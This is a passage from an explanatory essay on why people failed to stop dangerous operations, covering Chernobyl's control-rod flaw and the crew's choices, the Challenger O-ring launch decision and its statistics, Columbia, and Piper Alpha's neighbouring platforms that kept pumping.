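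In February 1984 the chief design organisation told the plants that it intended to set such a limit. No more than 150 of the 211 rods could be fully withdrawn, and the others would have to stay at least half a metre inside the core. The limit was never added to the operating procedures, and nobody explained the danger to the operators. According to INSAG-7, it was widely believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur. Even if adopted, the limit would have been weak. Shteynberg's commission calculated that a crew could have obeyed it with a reserve of only 3 to 5 rods.

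Another, earlier warning came in 1975, when a reactor at the Leningrad plant, running with far fewer than 15 rods in reserve, damaged its fuel and released radioactivity. The Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, but a ministry commission recommended only further calculations on whether the existing one was adequate. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect, and the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had really happened. At Three Mile Island, the warning about the emergency pumps got lost between departments that each thought another was handling it, whereas the Soviet designers had understood the rod problem and proposed a repair but did not make it.

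They kept quiet about the rod effect after the accident too. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, Vladimir Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute wrote to the institute's director blaming the rods and the void effect. The Soviet delegation left the rod effect out of its presentation in Vienna that August and blamed an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff. Western analysts who tried to reproduce the surge found they needed an extra source of reactivity and worked out the rod effect for themselves. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

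Less than six weeks after the accident, the authorities announced that operators would keep all the full-length rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core, and that the minimum reserve would double to 30. Shteynberg's commission took these changes as confirmation that the designers had already known how to make the reactor safer. Engineers later removed the water column beneath the graphite and added 24 fast rods that enter the core in under 2.5 seconds.

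### Which protections the crew switched off

To test how a system behaves in an emergency, people often have to disable any protections that would interrupt the test. AI developers do something similar when they evaluate a model with its safeguards removed. In 1986 the disabled protections were central to the case against the crew. The table shows how the verdict on each protection or limit changed.

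| Protection or limit | Verdict in 1986 | Verdict by 1992 | Did it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling, disconnected at 14:00 | Against the rules | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which the crew had | No |
| Automatic scram if both turbines stop, blocked at 00:43 | Against the rules, and would have saved the reactor | The rules required blocking it at low power | Probably not, since it would have dropped the same rods 36 seconds earlier |
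| Automatic scram on low water in the steam drums | Switched off | Still working, but at a lower setting than the rules required | No, in the advisory group's view |
| Turbine shutdown on low steam pressure, reset at 00:36 | Blocked | Allowed | No |
| Minimum power of 700 megawatts | Broken | No such rule existed | Yes, low power made the reactor unstable |
| Minimum reserve of 15 rods | Broken | Broken | Yes, it turned the scram into a hazard |

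Shteynberg's commission still counted disconnecting the emergency cooling as a violation, because one of the plant's documents permitted it and another did not. The advisory group accepted that the disconnection had played no part in the explosion, but was troubled that the crew had run the reactor for about 11 hours without a vital safety system, most of that time just to supply electricity.

The two blocked scrams might not have shut the reactor down safely, because they relied on the same faulty rods as the AZ-5 button. If the crew had followed the rules, the reactor would have scrammed at 00:34, when the water in the steam drums first dropped past the stricter setting. But the commission thought that any scram from about 00:30 might have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. The protections against excessive power, which the crew had left on, also relied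 on these rods, and they triggered three seconds after someone pressed the button, when the rods were already moving.

A crew could have reached the same state without breaking any rule. The commission described an ordinary automatic power reduction from full power, beginning with the permitted reserve of 26 rods. About an hour later, the reserve could have been below 15 with the reactor at 200 to 300 megawatts, and shutting it down could have ended the same way.

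The advisory group still thought that the operators had broken the reserve rule and badly misjudged the situation, above all by changing the test on the spot when the reactor was far from the planned conditions. Dyatlov (1995), in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, rejected even the revised account. A Soviet court had sentenced him to ten years in prison for his part in the accident, so he had a strong interest in the question. He disputed the group's claim that the high flow from the pumps had left the water entering the core close to boiling. Shteynberg's commission partly supports him on the pumps. It blamed the near-boiling water mainly on low power and thought that running eight pumps had, if anything, held back the surge.

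### When the crew could have called off the test

The first opportunity to stop the reactor came on the morning of 25 April, when the computer calculated a reserve of 13.2 rods, low enough that the procedures required a shutdown. The crew had some reason to doubt the figure, because an operator noted in the log that the program was leaving out 12 of the rods. The procedures did not cover unreliable calculations. The reactor kept running below the limit for about six hours with no ill effect, and people learn from such experiences to treat a limit as flexible.

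The grid controller's request at 14:00 gave them another chance to cancel the test. Cancelling would have had no immediate downside, but they might have had to wait a year to try again. The test could only be run while the reactor was shutting down, and the plant had managed just three attempts in four years.

The best opportunity to stop was at 00:28, when the power collapsed and the crew could have let the reactor shut down. After a shutdown, the procedures did not allow a restart without a reserve of at least 30 rods, and the last recorded figure was 26. After a partial reduction, the crew could raise the power again. A shutdown meant a fall to zero power, but the procedures did not say how to measure power, and the neutron detectors read zero while the reactor was still producing about 30 megawatts of heat. The crew chose the interpretation that let them continue the test, and the commission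 could not decide whether they had broken the rule.

At 01:00 the reactor was running at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700, and no rule prohibited operating at that level. Pressing AZ-5, the emergency shutdown button, might have caused the explosion then, twenty minutes before it happened. It was probably safer to lower the control rods a few at a time while watching the power, but nobody in the control room had any reason to prefer that to the emergency button.

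It was also hard for a junior operator to object. The reactor engineer could press the button on his own authority, but calling off the test meant overruling Dyatlov, who was there to see it done. *Could you have stopped Chernobyl?*, an online essay, imagines a guard who walks in on Dyatlov overruling alarmed technicians and must decide whether to throw him out. A commenter replied that television had invented the quarrel, citing an interview with Boris Stolyarchuk, one of the operators on duty. The commenter also said that nothing that night had indicated a problem with the reactor. The power collapse and the missed target did indicate a problem, but the commission found that once the test began, no reading gave anyone reason to intervene until someone pressed the button.

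Little evidence suggests that the crew was unusually reckless. Soviet psychologists compared Chernobyl's staff with staff at other nuclear plants and found them fairly typical. Shteynberg's commission gave more weight to a system of bonuses and penalties that favoured output over safety, and to a long-standing habit of reaching the goal whatever the consequences.

### Why someone pressed AZ-5

In 1986 the advisory group wrote that the operators saw the power climbing faster and faster and tried to stop it. The Soviet account that year suggested only that a rise in power might have prompted them to act. If the group was right, the crew recognised the danger and acted within seconds, but inserting the rods increased the power further.

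The other possibility is that nothing had alarmed the crew and they pressed AZ-5 as a routine step. The test had been running for 36 seconds, the reactor was due to shut down for maintenance anyway, and the plant's procedures listed AZ-5 as one of the ordinary ways to finish a planned shutdown.

Shteynberg's commission could not establish why the operators pressed the shutdown button. It found no increase in power during the test, and the alarms for high and rising power came only after they pressed it, which fits a routine shutdown better than an emergency. But the signal the commission cited to confirm this finding ended at 01:23:30, so power may have risen slightly in the last ten seconds before the button was pressed.

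## The Challenger launch decision, 1986: how a known fault became acceptable

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had argued that the rubber seals in those joints might not work in the cold, and Thiokol had at first recommended against launching. The safe option was to leave the shuttle on its launch pad until the weather warmed up, whereas at Chernobyl the emergency shutdown was itself dangerous.

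President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former Secretary of State, to investigate the accident. Most of the temperatures, times and testimony below come from the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

### The joint and its seals

Each booster was a stack of four steel segments packed with solid fuel. Workers joined the segments at the launch site, so engineers called the three connections between them "field joints". The rim of one segment slotted into a groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to keep the gas in, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the primary O-ring into the gap and seal it. If that failed, the secondary O-ring behind it was meant to seal the gap.

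In a 1977 test, engineers filled a case with water at high pressure, and the two sides of the joint bent apart instead of together, widening the gap by up to 0.052 inches. The rings therefore had to spring outwards fast enough to follow the moving metal. Thiokol later estimated that the secondary ring would seal if it had to take over within 0.17 seconds of ignition, but had only a slight chance of sealing after 0.33 seconds. Rubber stiffens in the cold and springs back more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

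Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported in 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. In 1978 and 1979 he drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, one of which warned of catastrophic failure. The commission found no reply to either. Thiokol doubted that the gap would cause significant trouble, and the design did not change.

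### How the damage became normal

Nobody expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it burned away 0.053 inches of a primary ring. Marshall did not mention the erosion at the top-level readiness review for the next flight or record it in its problem-tracking system.

In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA required a backup, so the programme needed a waiver, which an official at headquarters signed in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Many managers still thought of the secondary ring as a backup that would nearly always work.

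The gas damaged more rings in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. On that reasoning, erosion below the limit was acceptable, and NASA approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The margin was about 5%, but it grew when a later test showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal.

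One of NASA's safety checks probably made the damage more common. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings to look for leaks. They had raised the pressure so that the putty could not hide a bad seal, but the air blew holes in the putty, and the holes focused hot gas on the ring. According to the Rogers Commission's table of flights, field-joint rings had damage on one of the eight flights examined before the pressure was raised to its full level and on six of the fifteen after. Thiokol and Marshall knew about the holes but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure that each ring could seal.

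Flight 51-C, in January 1985, was the coldest launch up to then, with the O-rings at 53°F. In two field joints, gas got past the primary ring before the ring sealed, which is called blow-by, and blackened the grease behind it. For the first time, heat reached a secondary ring. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could have the same problem, but that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Marshall's 18-page briefing on the problem was cut to one page before it reached headquarters, and that page did not mention temperature.

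Thiokol then squeezed O-rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart at about the speed at which the joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes. The test was harsher than a launch, because gas pressure also helps push the ring into place in a real joint, but it showed that a drop of 25 degrees greatly slowed the ring's recovery.

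In June 1985 engineers took apart a booster from an April flight and found that the primary ring in the nozzle joint, a different joint lower down the booster, had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and the secondary ring had started to erode too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint. By Marshall's definition, this meant the shuttle could not fly until someone had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

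He argued that technicians had missed the bad ring because they had checked that joint at too low a pressure, and that they now used a higher one. But Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that the erosion limit for the field joints came from the same kind of analysis, so the analysis's failure on the nozzle joint should have cast doubt on that limit too.

By this time several Thiokol engineers were alarmed. Boisjoly wrote to his vice-president in July that a similar failure in a field joint could kill a crew. In August the two organisations told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good secondary seal was "most critical" but that it was safe to keep flying. Thiokol set up a task force, but in October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, wrote a memo that began with the word "HELP!" and described the obstruction the task force faced.

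On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, staff at Marshall marked the O-ring problem as closed. Marshall had asked Thiokol to clear old items from the problem list, and Thiokol had proposed closing this one although its engineers were still looking for a fix. When Thiokol's Brian Russell was asked why he had suggested closing an unsolved problem, he said that it was "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said the problem had been marked closed in error.

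### The evening of 27 January

Ebeling and his colleagues in Utah learned at about 2:30 p.m. Florida time that the launch pad would be below freezing overnight. In a first call with NASA at 5:45, Thiokol favoured waiting until noon or the afternoon of the next day. Judson Lovingood, the deputy shuttle project manager at Marshall, took this as a recommendation to delay. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, who was on the same call, thought Thiokol had only raised some questions that needed looking into.

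A second call began at 8:45 with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly argued that a cold primary ring would seal more slowly, and that by the time it failed, the joint might have opened too far for the secondary ring to help. NASA asked him to quantify this, and he said he couldn't. Somebody pointed out that a flight launched at 75°F had also had blow-by. Boisjoly, who had inspected the boosters himself, replied that the soot from the cold flight was much worse.

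Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then recommended not launching until the O-rings reached 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, supported him. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

Mulloy thought the data did not support the limit. He argued that the secondary ring would be in position to seal during the first moments after ignition, when blow-by was likely. He also objected to creating a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and said that a 53°F limit might mean waiting until April. The existing criteria set no temperature limit for the joints, though he later told the Rogers Commission that they set one of 31°F for the air.

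Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the break lasted about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, began by saying they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint on a pad for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he felt nobody was listening. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision without asking the engineers to vote.

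At 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, went on arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz in person. He could see why NASA disputed 53°F, but not why it would accept a recommendation to fly below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor was approved for. Mulloy answered that the 40°F figure referred to the average temperature of the fuel, then about 55°F. McDonald called that asinine, because such a large mass of fuel would cool only a few degrees even in air at 100 below zero.

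Later that night Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the shuttle programme, to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering parts of the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings. Neither Aldrich nor the launch director knew that Thiokol had objected, and the launch director testified that he would have waited if he had known. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the earlier call with Thiokol.

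Hardy promised not to overrule Thiokol, which gave the contractor something close to the power to stop the launch. Its engineers had interpreted the warning signs correctly, and its managers could have prevented the launch by repeating their nine o'clock recommendation against it.

### How the burden of proof moved

In an ordinary readiness review, Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were safe, so an unresolved doubt was a reason not to fly. Lund first applied that standard and recommended that the shuttle wait, because nobody knew how the O-rings would behave below 53°F.

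NASA's managers rejected this reasoning and questioned whether the data showed that cold was dangerous. McDonald told the Rogers Commission that the managers had asked for more data to show that temperature could make the problem worse than Thiokol had said. The engineers had none. In the private discussion, Mason drew some comfort from the test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing, but that was evidence about damaged rings, not cold ones. In his final fax, Kilminster accepted that colder rings would be harder and take longer to seat, but he described the temperature data as inconclusive and recommended launching. By eleven o'clock the lack of data, which Thiokol had given at nine as its reason to wait, had become part of the case for launching.

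Lund said he noticed the reversal only days later. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he testified, and he and his colleagues could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible. Five of the seals had held, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

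The burden of proof works like a threshold in the C/L rule. Someone who demands proof of danger will stop only when the probability of disaster is close to 1, while someone who demands proof of safety will stop unless it is very low. Most real evidence falls in between, so whoever sets the burden often determines whether the operation stops.

The form of Thiokol's recommendation made it easier to attack. The engineers needed a delay of only some hours or days, which would have caused little disruption, but they proposed a general temperature limit, and Mulloy objected to the delays it would cause all winter. The 53°F limit was also hard to defend because it was only the coldest temperature that a crew had survived, and the flight at that temperature had the worst blow-by of any.

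Something similar happened the next morning. Pipes had been left running to keep them from freezing, and the water had covered the launch tower in ice. Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the winged part of the shuttle), worried that ice might strike its heat-resistant tiles. A Rockwell vice-president told Aldrich's team that his company could not assure them that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this as a caution rather than an objection. The Rogers Commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but thought that NASA had again appeared to want proof that launching was unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident. But this was the second reversal of the burden of proof within twelve hours, and it involved a different contractor and a different NASA manager, which suggests that the problem went beyond one tense phone call.

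### What the earlier flights showed

The argument that temperature made no difference rested on flights with damaged rings. NASA had recovered and examined the boosters from 23 flights, and seven of those flights had damage in a field joint, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest and warmest each had two damaged primary rings, and the others had one each. Damage shows no clear trend with temperature across these seven flights.

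The mistake is to leave out the flights with no damage. Including them gives a very different picture:

| Joint temperature at launch | Damage in a field joint | No damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 flights | 0 flights |
| 66°F or above | 3 flights | 16 flights |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 8,855, or about 0.4%. All four also came after the increase in leak-check pressure, which could also explain the damage. But among the fifteen flights with the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damage and only two of the eleven warm ones did, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. Both percentages make the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because the line between cold and warm flights was chosen after looking at the results.

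The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis in 1989, in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. They used logistic regression, which fits a curve to yes-or-no outcomes. If p is the probability of damage to a ring and T is the temperature, the model is:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bT

In *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, a worked example for students, Simonoff (1999) fits this model to the six primary field-joint rings on each flight and gets a = 5.085 and b = −0.1156. Each extra degree cuts the odds of damage by about 11%. At 31°F, the temperature of the joint at launch, the model gives each ring an 82% chance of damage, or about five damaged rings out of six. Leaving out the unusual flight at 75°F raises the chance for each ring to 96%.

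Most damaged rings still sealed, so Dalal and his colleagues also estimated the chances that gas would get past a damaged primary ring and that the secondary ring would then fail. They put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. Waiting for a 60°F day would have lowered the probability by about 11 percentage points. Under the C/L rule, that was worth doing unless the delay cost more than about a ninth as much as losing the shuttle and its crew.

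These numbers are less reliable than they look, because the coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer than Challenger's launch and nothing in the flight record shows that the curve keeps its shape at that temperature. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call this an "enormous extrapolation" and argue that logistic regression is the wrong tool for it. They prefer a model that also uses the judgement of experts who understand the seals, as Boisjoly and Thompson did on the night of the decision.

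### What the engineers could have calculated

Nobody could have produced the 13% figure that evening, because it required a model of joint failure built from data that the statisticians had time to assemble after the accident. Anyone who has the joint temperature for every flight can do the count in the table above by hand. The Rogers Commission concluded that a careful analysis would have revealed the link between cold and damage, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done one.

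Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, put much of the blame on the engineers' charts. In his 1997 book *Visual Explanations* he argued that they had reached the right conclusion but had scattered the evidence, and that a single plot of damage against temperature would have stopped the launch. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that the engineers did not have all the temperatures Tufte assumed they had. They also criticised his plot for combining different kinds of damage and for comparing past O-ring temperatures with a forecast of air temperature.

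Their point about kinds of damage is strong. Boisjoly's main concern was blow-by, and only two flights had had it in a field joint, at 53°F and 75°F. Two points cannot establish a trend, so he relied on the colour of the soot and the tests with metal plates. Simonoff adds that the misleading list of seven damaged flights was not among the charts Thiokol faxed that night. Two employees drew it up afterwards to illustrate the argument, and the faxed charts were even less informative.

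The result may also have depended on luck. In the statistics handout *Challenger*, Cherry wonders what people would have concluded if the 75°F flight had had one damaged ring instead of two. The incomplete data would then have shown more damage at lower temperatures, and a faulty method might have produced the correct answer.

A better chart would have answered the objection about the 75°F flight and might have given Lund enough confidence to hold his position. But Tufte probably expected too much of it. All four cold flights had landed safely, and a manager who wanted proof that the joint would fail could have pointed that out.

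### Did people break the rules or follow them?

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed process in which managers at Marshall kept problems to themselves, and it concluded that Thiokol had reversed its recommendation "to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly also felt that his managers were under great pressure. Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who coined the term "normalization of deviance", began her research expecting to find that managers knew the risk and broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules.

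In her account, engineers met an unexpected result, studied it, found a reason to think it was safe and recorded that reason in the way NASA required. The next flight started from the new standard. Even a waiver was a formal NASA procedure with its own paperwork. The engineers who opposed the launch had also taken part in this process. Seven weeks before the launch, McDonald himself had signed Thiokol's request to close the O-ring problem.

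Testimony to the commission shows how the rules let managers accept the fault. Aldrich testified that the booster project had not considered erosion an anomaly, so nobody logged it in the system that reported anomalies to his office. The launch criteria set no temperature limit for the joints, and when Mulloy was asked why he had not told Aldrich about Thiokol's objections, he replied that nobody had violated a launch criterion and the flight needed no waiver.

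But Vaughan's conclusion is too generous in places. Although NASA's system for accepting risk worked largely as designed, its system for telling senior managers about risk did not. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and Marshall did not. Aldrich also thought that headquarters and Marshall had broken the documented reporting rules in 1985, when they discussed the joint without involving his office.

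In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman concentrated on the faulty reasoning. He wrote that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next. Gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which the rings would fail, and he also attacked the claim that this gave them a "safety factor of three." If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

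The shuttle's 24 successful flights were too few to justify the confidence that managers drew from them. Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Even if the true risk had been 1 in 20, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been 29%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 24 successes rule out only risks above about 12% per flight.

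Vaughan explained why capable people did not recognize the error Feynman identified: each decision to accept the fault came with calculations, tests and signatures. The two differ more about motive. Feynman suspected that managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability, perhaps to secure funding, but Vaughan thought most of them believed what they said.

Her account is weaker on the last evening. She regarded Marshall's tough questions as normal for NASA, and Hardy testified the same. But Lund said he had never heard Marshall push toward launching before. Mason denied that the remarks had influenced him much, though he had an obvious reason to say so. Pressure from a customer explains the sudden reversal better than a culture that had developed over years, although the culture does explain why the managers could find a respectable technical argument for it within half an hour.

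### Columbia, 2003

Seventeen years later NASA lost another shuttle in a similar way. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Foam had damaged tiles since the earliest flights, although the design requirements did not allow this, and NASA had gradually come to treat it as a maintenance issue. Engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit to assess the damage, but managers did not pursue them. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew members.

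The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had again had to prove that the situation was unsafe, and this time they needed the images to do so. A different part failed, most of the people were different, and NASA had reorganised its safety staff after Challenger, so it is hard to blame either accident mainly on a few bad managers. The board's finding is not entirely independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory, though, because she testified to the board and helped write the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents.

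## Piper Alpha, 1988: neighbouring platforms that kept pumping into a fire

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. On the night of 6 July 1988 it exploded and burned, killing 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers. The operator in its control room pressed the emergency stop straight after the first explosion. But two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, which sent their oil ashore through the same pipeline, kept pumping, one for about 40 minutes and the other for about an hour. Some of their oil probably ran back into the fire. The people who could have stopped the oil were on separate platforms, worked for two companies and had lost contact with Piper, whereas most of the people arguing about the seals before the Challenger launch had been on the same phone call.

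Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which sat for 180 days and reported in November 1990. Most of the physical evidence had sunk and none of Piper's senior managers had survived, so he relied heavily on witnesses. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) summarises his findings and is the source of most of the times below.

### How the platforms were connected

Four large pipelines met at Piper. Sylvester-Evans (1990) learned their lengths and contents while working on the investigation for the Crown, and gives them in *Background to the Piper Alpha Tragedy*.

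| Pipeline | Length | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Oil to the Flotta terminal in Orkney | 127 miles | About 70,000 tonnes |
| Gas from Tartan | 11.5 miles | 450 tonnes |
| Gas to MCP-01, a compression platform | 33.5 miles | 1,280 tonnes |
| Gas to and from Claymore | 21.5 miles | 260 tonnes |

The processing equipment on Piper held about 80 tonnes of oil and gas, and the three gas pipelines connected to the platform held roughly 25 times as much fuel.

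Texaco ran Tartan, and Occidental ran Claymore and Piper. Tartan sent its oil to Claymore, and oil from both platforms joined Piper's oil pipeline about 20 miles west of Piper and flowed on to Flotta.

### The pump without its safety valve

Piper's gas plant produced condensate, a liquid that is mostly propane. One of two pumps, A or B, pushed it into the oil pipeline. On 6 July the day shift took pump A out of service for maintenance but did not start the work. Under a separate permit, other workers removed the pump's pressure relief valve for testing. They ran out of time to put it back, so they covered the open pipe with a metal disc.

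At about 21:45 pump B stopped and would not restart. The night shift knew that pump A was waiting for maintenance, but not that its relief valve was missing. The valve belonged on the floor above, about 15 metres away. Its permit was in the safety office, where staff filed suspended permits by trade, so someone who looked up the pump would not necessarily find the valve's permit. Lord Cullen concluded that the crew had probably tried to bring pump A back into service, and that about 30 kilograms of condensate had escaped around the loose disc in the valve's place and ignited. According to Sylvester-Evans, the first gas alarm sounded only a minute or two before the explosion, and an operator was on his way to investigate it.

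Restarting the pump was also a decision about whether to stop, and leaving it off would have caused little disruption. Some television documentaries have claimed that the platform was about to lose all its power. Geoff Bollands, the control room operator, later denied this and wrote that at worst the crew would have had to stop making condensate and burn off the gas. But they had no reason to think starting the pump was dangerous, so avoiding even a small disruption would have seemed reason enough to start it.

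Occidental had planned to shut down the whole platform during a major overhaul that summer, but some time before the fire it decided to keep producing while the work went on. If Piper had been shut down, nobody would have needed pump A that night.

### How the oil fed the fire

Bollands's emergency stop shut off the wells and should have sealed the oil pipeline. The explosion had already broken through the walls on either side of the gas compressors, because those walls were designed to resist fire, not blasts. It wrecked the control room and damaged oil and condensate pipes in the next module. Black smoke covered the helicopter deck within about a minute.

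The valve on the oil pipeline appears not to have closed tightly. With Piper's own pumps off, oil from Claymore and Tartan could flow back to Piper more easily than on to Flotta. The oil came out of the broken pipe, flooded the floor and spilled onto the deck below. That deck was an open steel grating, but divers had laid rubber mats on it, so the oil collected and burned there instead of falling into the sea. The flames reached the gas pipelines.

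| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:00 | First explosion on Piper |
| 22:04 | Piper's radio operator sends his first mayday |
| 22:08 | Fire forces him to abandon the radio room |
| Shortly before 22:20 | The managers of Claymore and Tartan know that Piper has exploded and is burning, but wait for orders from shore |
| 22:20 | The Tartan gas pipeline bursts at Piper |
| About 22:40 | Tartan begins to shut down oil production |
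| 22:50 | The MCP-01 gas pipeline bursts |
| About 23:00 | Claymore begins to shut down oil production |
| 23:20 | The Claymore gas pipeline bursts |

Macleod and Richardson believe nobody could have saved the platform after the first burst, at 22:20. Both neighbouring platforms stopped pumping later than that, Tartan about 36 minutes after the first mayday and Claymore about 56.

The effect of a faster stop is less certain. Macleod and Richardson think that shutting the oil pipelines earlier would probably have made a difference. Sylvester-Evans, writing before Lord Cullen reported, said only that the backflow might have contributed to the fire. If the two managers had stopped pumping as soon as they knew Piper was burning, they would have done so at most a few minutes before the first gas pipeline burst. For a good chance of preventing the burst, they would have needed to stop at the first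 mayday, when they knew almost nothing. Their delay probably made the fire worse, but the evidence does not show that it caused the loss of the platform.

### Why closing the gas pipelines would not have been enough

Oil barely compresses, so when the pumps stop, the pressure in an oil pipeline drops quickly and so does the flow through a leak. High-pressure gas keeps expanding and escaping long after the supply stops, like air from a punctured tyre.

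The emergency valves for Piper's gas pipelines were on the platform. Closing them kept gas out of Piper's equipment, but the fire was heating the pipes on the other side of the valves, which were still open to all the gas in the pipelines. When the Tartan pipeline burst, it released about 3 tonnes of gas a second at first.

The other platforms could have burned off gas from their ends of the pipelines, but only slowly. About 33 million cubic feet (roughly 750 tonnes) of Tartan gas passed through Piper on a normal day. A flare burning at that rate would need about 14 hours to empty the Tartan pipeline, but the fire burst it in 20 minutes. Macleod and Richardson conclude that even a prompt attempt would almost certainly have failed. Occidental had known about the problem since at least 1986, when a report it commissioned warned that the gas pipelines would take hours to depressurise and could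 feed a fire that would be almost impossible to fight.

Seabed valves could have held back most of the gas. Lord Cullen recalled in 2018, in The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha*, that management had rejected them as impractical and relied on the platform's emergency valves. Someone would therefore have had to decide to install seabed valves years before the fire.

### Why the neighbours kept pumping

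Macleod and Richardson attribute the late shutdowns to lost communications. Piper was the hub of the local communication network as well as of the pipelines, so the explosion cut links between the other platforms too. Nobody on Piper could tell Claymore and Tartan that the oil valve was leaking, or ask them to stop pumping. Nor could the crews on those platforms tell from Piper's silence whether it had a damaged radio or was being destroyed.

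Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* states that the crews of Claymore and Tartan could see the fire but did not feel empowered to stop without instructions from shore. According to BTW Media, the operators of each platform controlled its production and shutdown, and Piper's manager had no direct control over the others. The managers of Claymore and Tartan therefore had the authority to stop their own platforms, but they behaved as though the decision belonged to someone in Aberdeen, who was much further away and could not see the fire. The authority to stop a system is less useful to a manager who expects to need permission, because asking takes time.

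The managers also had some reason to think that Piper could cope. It had isolation valves, its own fire pumps and a support vessel nearby with powerful water cannon. Most offshore leaks ended harmlessly. Larken (1995) wrote in *Practical Emergency Management* that companies were reporting about 100 gas releases a year, about a tenth of them as big as the one that started the Piper disaster. These figures date from after the accident, when companies may have been reporting leaks more carefully, but they suggest how often a leak of that size ended without disaster. However, a mayday from a burning platform was a much stronger warning than a gas leak, and the managers had less excuse for relying on that experience once they had seen the fire.

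### What it costs to start again

The remaining explanation is money. Road Safety Education Victoria's teaching case, *SS4U Module 1 Tutorial case study Piper Alpha*, blames the failure to shut down on company pressure to maintain production. That is plausible, but the teaching case is weaker evidence than the inquiry's findings about communications, and it does not show that either manager was thinking about the cost of restarting.

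Restart costs can still affect a decision like this one. If starting up again costs F, and each hour of lost output costs r, then a stop lasting h hours costs:

C = F + rh

When the restart cost F is large, a ten-minute precautionary stop costs nearly as much as one lasting several hours. An operator then has a strong reason to wait for confirmation, because stopping for a false alarm would waste all of F. In the first section's calculation, a higher C also justifies a longer check before stopping. Restart costs may therefore lead people to stop late even if they would never refuse to stop.

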